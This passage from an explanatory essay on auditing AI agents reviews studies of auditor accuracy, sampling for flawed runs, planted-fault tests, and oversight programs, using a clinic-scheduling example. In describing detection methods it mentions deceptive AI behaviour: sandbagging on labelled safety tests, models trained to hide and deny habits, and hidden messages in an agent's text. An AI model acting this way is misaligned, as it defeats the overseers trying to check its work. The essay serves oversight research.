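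The second builder must also work without the first agent's conclusions. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) measured the effect of sharing those conclusions. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing certificate, at one of the first five steps, and a separate language model, acting as auditor, had to name that step.

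When one of the two models played the agents, none of the six agents suspected the right step in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor named the right step 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents, but 4.1% of the time when it read the agents' reports, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Arslan then deleted from each report only the clause in which the agent named the step it suspected, and the auditor's accuracy with the reports rose to 45.2%.

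Where an agent had suspected the right step, deleting its conclusions lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. At these rates, leaving out the conclusions helps if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did 8.5 to 39 percentage points better without a wrong suggestion, so a more capable auditor doesn't remove the problem. In a second test, on software delivery, the deletion helped more when agents were wrong and did not clearly lower accuracy when they were right. At the clinic, the second builder should receive the 412 consultation times without the note "average 6 minutes".

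### How many runs to check

Few organisations could do all this for every run, so they have to sample. If a fraction p of runs contains a flawed model, the chance that n random runs include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance that the sample includes at least one flawed model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But if the auditor recognises only half of the flawed models, the effective rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding one in 300 runs falls to 78%, and a 95% chance requires about 600 runs. A clean result from 300 runs is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the auditor recognised every flawed model.

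In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to plan their checks of agent tests. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 transcripts if human readers caught 80% of flaws, or about 120 if an AI scanner caught 50%. They then measured what two scanners, built on different language models, actually caught.

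| Flaw in the test | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% |
| The answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% |
| A tool was broken | 74% | 17% |

An auditor who planned on 50% would have taken too small a sample in five of the eight cases. For broken tools, only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags were correct, partly because the scanner lacked the information that setting up the software was part of one test.

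The human labels behind these figures are also imperfect. Mohl and colleagues report that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements and may have missed flaws in long transcripts. The reviewers could also see the scanners' findings while grading, and Arslan's results suggest this could have influenced them.

Their sampling method would suit a clinic with many runs and few reviewers. They chose up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then weighted each one by how many transcripts it represented. This lets reviewers spend more time on likely problems and still use the unflagged transcripts to estimate how much the scanner misses. But estimating a scanner's detection rate with reasonable precision takes about 100 confirmed flaws. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts at a flaw rate of 10%, or about 10,000 at 1%.

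### Testing automated auditors with planted faults

Researchers can avoid most of that reading by planting the faults themselves. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does this with the traces of research agents. A language model edited one step or passage of a trace to insert a single error, such as a misreading of a search result, and left the rest alone. Two people confirmed that the edited version contained the error and the original didn't. An AI judge then scored both versions and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

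The best judge for each type of error preferred the version without the error in 45.7% of cases for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. No judge was best at all three. A tie counted as a failure, so a score under 50% doesn't mean the judge preferred the faulty version. Many judges probably noticed no difference. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken.

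An auditor must also avoid flagging sound runs. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an AI auditor that read agents' actions caught 81.5% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. If an auditor with those rates checked 1,000 runs, ten of which contained a flawed model, it would flag about eight of those ten and 117 of the others, so only one flag in 16 would be correct. The researchers also tried simple rules for deciding when to call the auditor. After they tuned the rules and the auditor's instructions, the system caught 72.8% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe ones, using less than a third of the tokens. In the same example, one flag in nine would be correct.

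Software can do much better on faults that break an exact rule. *CascadeLedger* (2026) presents a checker for systems that divide work among several language models. It rejected 99.8% of 2,304 traces with planted faults, such as a model reading information that the log didn't record, and it rejected none of the clean traces. The researchers also calculated that accepting the faulty trace would have changed the conclusion of a comparison between systems in 34% of cases. Auditors of runtime models could use a similar measure, since a missing variable matters only if it would have changed the agent's action.

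Having the auditor demonstrate each fault can also reduce false alarms. The auditor in *Veritas* (2026) reads the programs that grade AI agents and writes answers designed to fool them. A second AI tries to refute each finding, and the researchers count a fault only after running the answer through the grader. In a benchmark called DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to an otherwise correct solution with one piece missing. The researchers tested the auditor on one correct grader and one with a planted fault, a sensible but very small check. At the clinic, an auditor could support the claim "this script ignores long consultations" by presenting a morning of appointments for which the script gets the wait badly wrong.

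In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors that can question a model as well as read its output. They trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny them. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then talked to each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the tested model to complete.

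Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded over 80% of the time when the researchers had planted the habit by training the model on documents describing it, but the tool added far less when they had trained the model on examples of the behaviour.

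That dependence limits what any test with planted faults can show. None of these studies planted a false assumption in a model that an agent built during its task, so their detection rates don't apply directly to such models. A clinic could run a closer test with 50 sound queue scripts and a copy of each with one variable removed. Even then, the auditor might be better at detecting omissions that a tester thought of than those an agent makes by itself.

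### Writing the question as a program

People also have to turn a general worry into something they can test. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) sets out a plan to train an AI assistant to do this. The assistant would treat the AI system under study as an environment. Its actions would be prompting the system, retraining it and changing its activations, and its measurements would be the system's outputs and activations. It would write each oversight question as a Python program, which Transluce calls a Pythonic world model.

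One of Transluce's examples concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each to the model twice, once with the label "SAFETY EVAL" and once without. Another AI rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. Finding out when the model sandbags then means working out which kinds of task are likely, given that the program reports a gap.

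A similar program for the clinic might be:

```
def ignores_variation(clinic, k=20):
    even  = [run_agent(clinic, spread=0) for _ in range(k)]
    mixed = [run_agent(clinic, spread=5) for _ in range(k)]
    output(abs(mean(even) - mean(mixed)) < 0.1)
    output(clinic)
```

Here `run_agent` returns the number of patients the agent books per hour, and `spread` is how much consultation lengths vary, in minutes, around the same average. The first output is true if the extra variation hardly changes the schedule. The program prints this result before the description of the clinic, so a language model that learns to predict such printouts in order learns to infer from a result the conditions that probably produced it.

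Transluce wants to run about 100,000 programs on 10,000 inputs each and train the assistant on the outputs, which would total roughly a trillion tokens. The assistant would return a program and the inputs that produce the behaviour. The plan's main attraction is that a person could run the program to check the answer, rather than having to trust the assistant's explanation.

The results are still only hopes, which Transluce has divided into stages with signs of success for each. The plan also depends on several assumptions:

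- Any well-defined oversight question can become such a program. Transluce supports this with worked examples.
- The training inputs resemble real situations. Transluce acknowledges that unnatural inputs could lead to poor inferences, even though the recorded outputs are correct.
- The AI judge inside the program is reliable. Running the code establishes what rating the judge gave, which may differ from how good the answer was. The results from *Time to REFLECT* are a reason to check.
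- The program captures the question. A model that recognises tests without the label could sandbag on both versions and show no gap. The clinic program would flag an agent that books two patients an hour, although variation hardly matters there.

Human raters would judge whether the programs match the questions, but only near the end of the plan. For a runtime model, `run_agent` also has to start from a saved state.

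### Whether reading the world model would be enough

A far more ambitious claim is that a complete reading of an AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe. Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), considers an advanced AI whose world model people can read and edit, while its plans and values stay hidden. The essay argues that this would suffice for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. The argument has five main premises:

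1. Training rewards what people can measure, but people care about abstract things, such as wellbeing. A readable world model would let developers find the abstract concept and make it the AI's target.
2. The concepts will be recognisable. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, useful concepts reflect the structure of the world, so different minds arrive at similar ones.
3. The concepts will share a format, because the AI's planner and its learned habits all need to use them. Researchers who worked out the format could read everything at once.
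4. The world model will be in one place. Almost any fact may matter to any plan, so a capable AI gains by connecting them. If its opponent at chess is also arguing with it, the argument may affect the game.
5. The world model will have distinct parts, because quick habits work better when each can respond to a particular concept.

Developers could then retrain the AI to pursue a concept they had found, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker to use it.

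The fourth premise has the most evidence against it, some of which Ruthenis cites. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers haven't yet found the unified model, or that only more capable systems will have one. The premise looks false for current agents, which spread their knowledge over notes, files, tools and model weights.

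A reader of the essay objected that two agents can describe the world in the same way but want different things. Ruthenis replied that the argument is consistent with this, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want to produce paperclips. The plan is to read the concepts in one AI's world model and then build or train an agent that cares about the right ones. The reader answered that the plan might look successful when it wasn't, and that the consequences of such a mistake are too serious to risk.

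The reply helps a developer who can build a new agent, but not an auditor who must assess an existing one. A clinic agent may correctly predict a long wait and still accept it, so the auditor also needs to know the agent's goal and whether the prediction affected its choice.

Other commenters doubted that a world model would contain the right concepts. One argued that it may divide the same facts in many ways, with several rough matches for a human concept, and that training determines which ones it leaves out. Ruthenis accepted that "human values" may be too muddled to find, but expected targets such as "do what I mean" to be clearer. Another commenter was confident about finding chairs but doubtful about values. These disagreements are about the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ruthenis takes as a starting point. Earlier results offer it limited support at best, since predictors that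 behave alike can differ internally.

A commenter suggested building an agent whose world model consists of ordinary language, equations and code, which is close to today's runtime models. Ruthenis expected that the text would drift into strange wording and might carry hidden messages, and that the approach would need far too much computing power. The objection about computing power has not held for single tasks, because coding agents now keep such models for entire games. The drift is a more serious concern, and GPT-6 Astra's private shorthand for game rules may be a mild case of it.

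### Making validity an object of oversight

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a policy brief by Dan Ho and coauthors at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), deals mainly with models of physical environments, such as those developers use to train robots. According to Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, the brief's central idea is that rules for AI, which have so far covered what a system generates and what it may do, should also cover whether the environment it has learned is valid. An error in that environment can spread to every system that trains in it and every certificate that relies on it.

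The law school's post adds this idea to an existing set of principles for AI. Whoever deploys the system would have to validate the learned environment before relying on it. This duty would depend on the intended use, not the type of model, and would apply when predictions move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certificate. The principles also call for real-world tests, safe behaviour in conditions the environment leaves out, and a timestamped record linking what the system perceived, inferred and did.

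The evidence for such a judgement is often missing. Ho and coauthors conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. The post therefore offers questions instead of fixed requirements, including what the environment must represent for this use, where it stops being reliable, and who can halt deployment if the evidence is inadequate.

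The paper was written with lasting simulators in mind, and a clinic schedule might not count as a safety decision. But tying validation to use suits runtime models, because it doesn't depend on how the model was made or how long that took. In the decision record, 39 seconds passed between the script's prediction and the agent's log entry. A harness could use that time to run last month's appointments through the script and compare the results with the recorded waits, then hold back the schedule until a person had looked at any large error.
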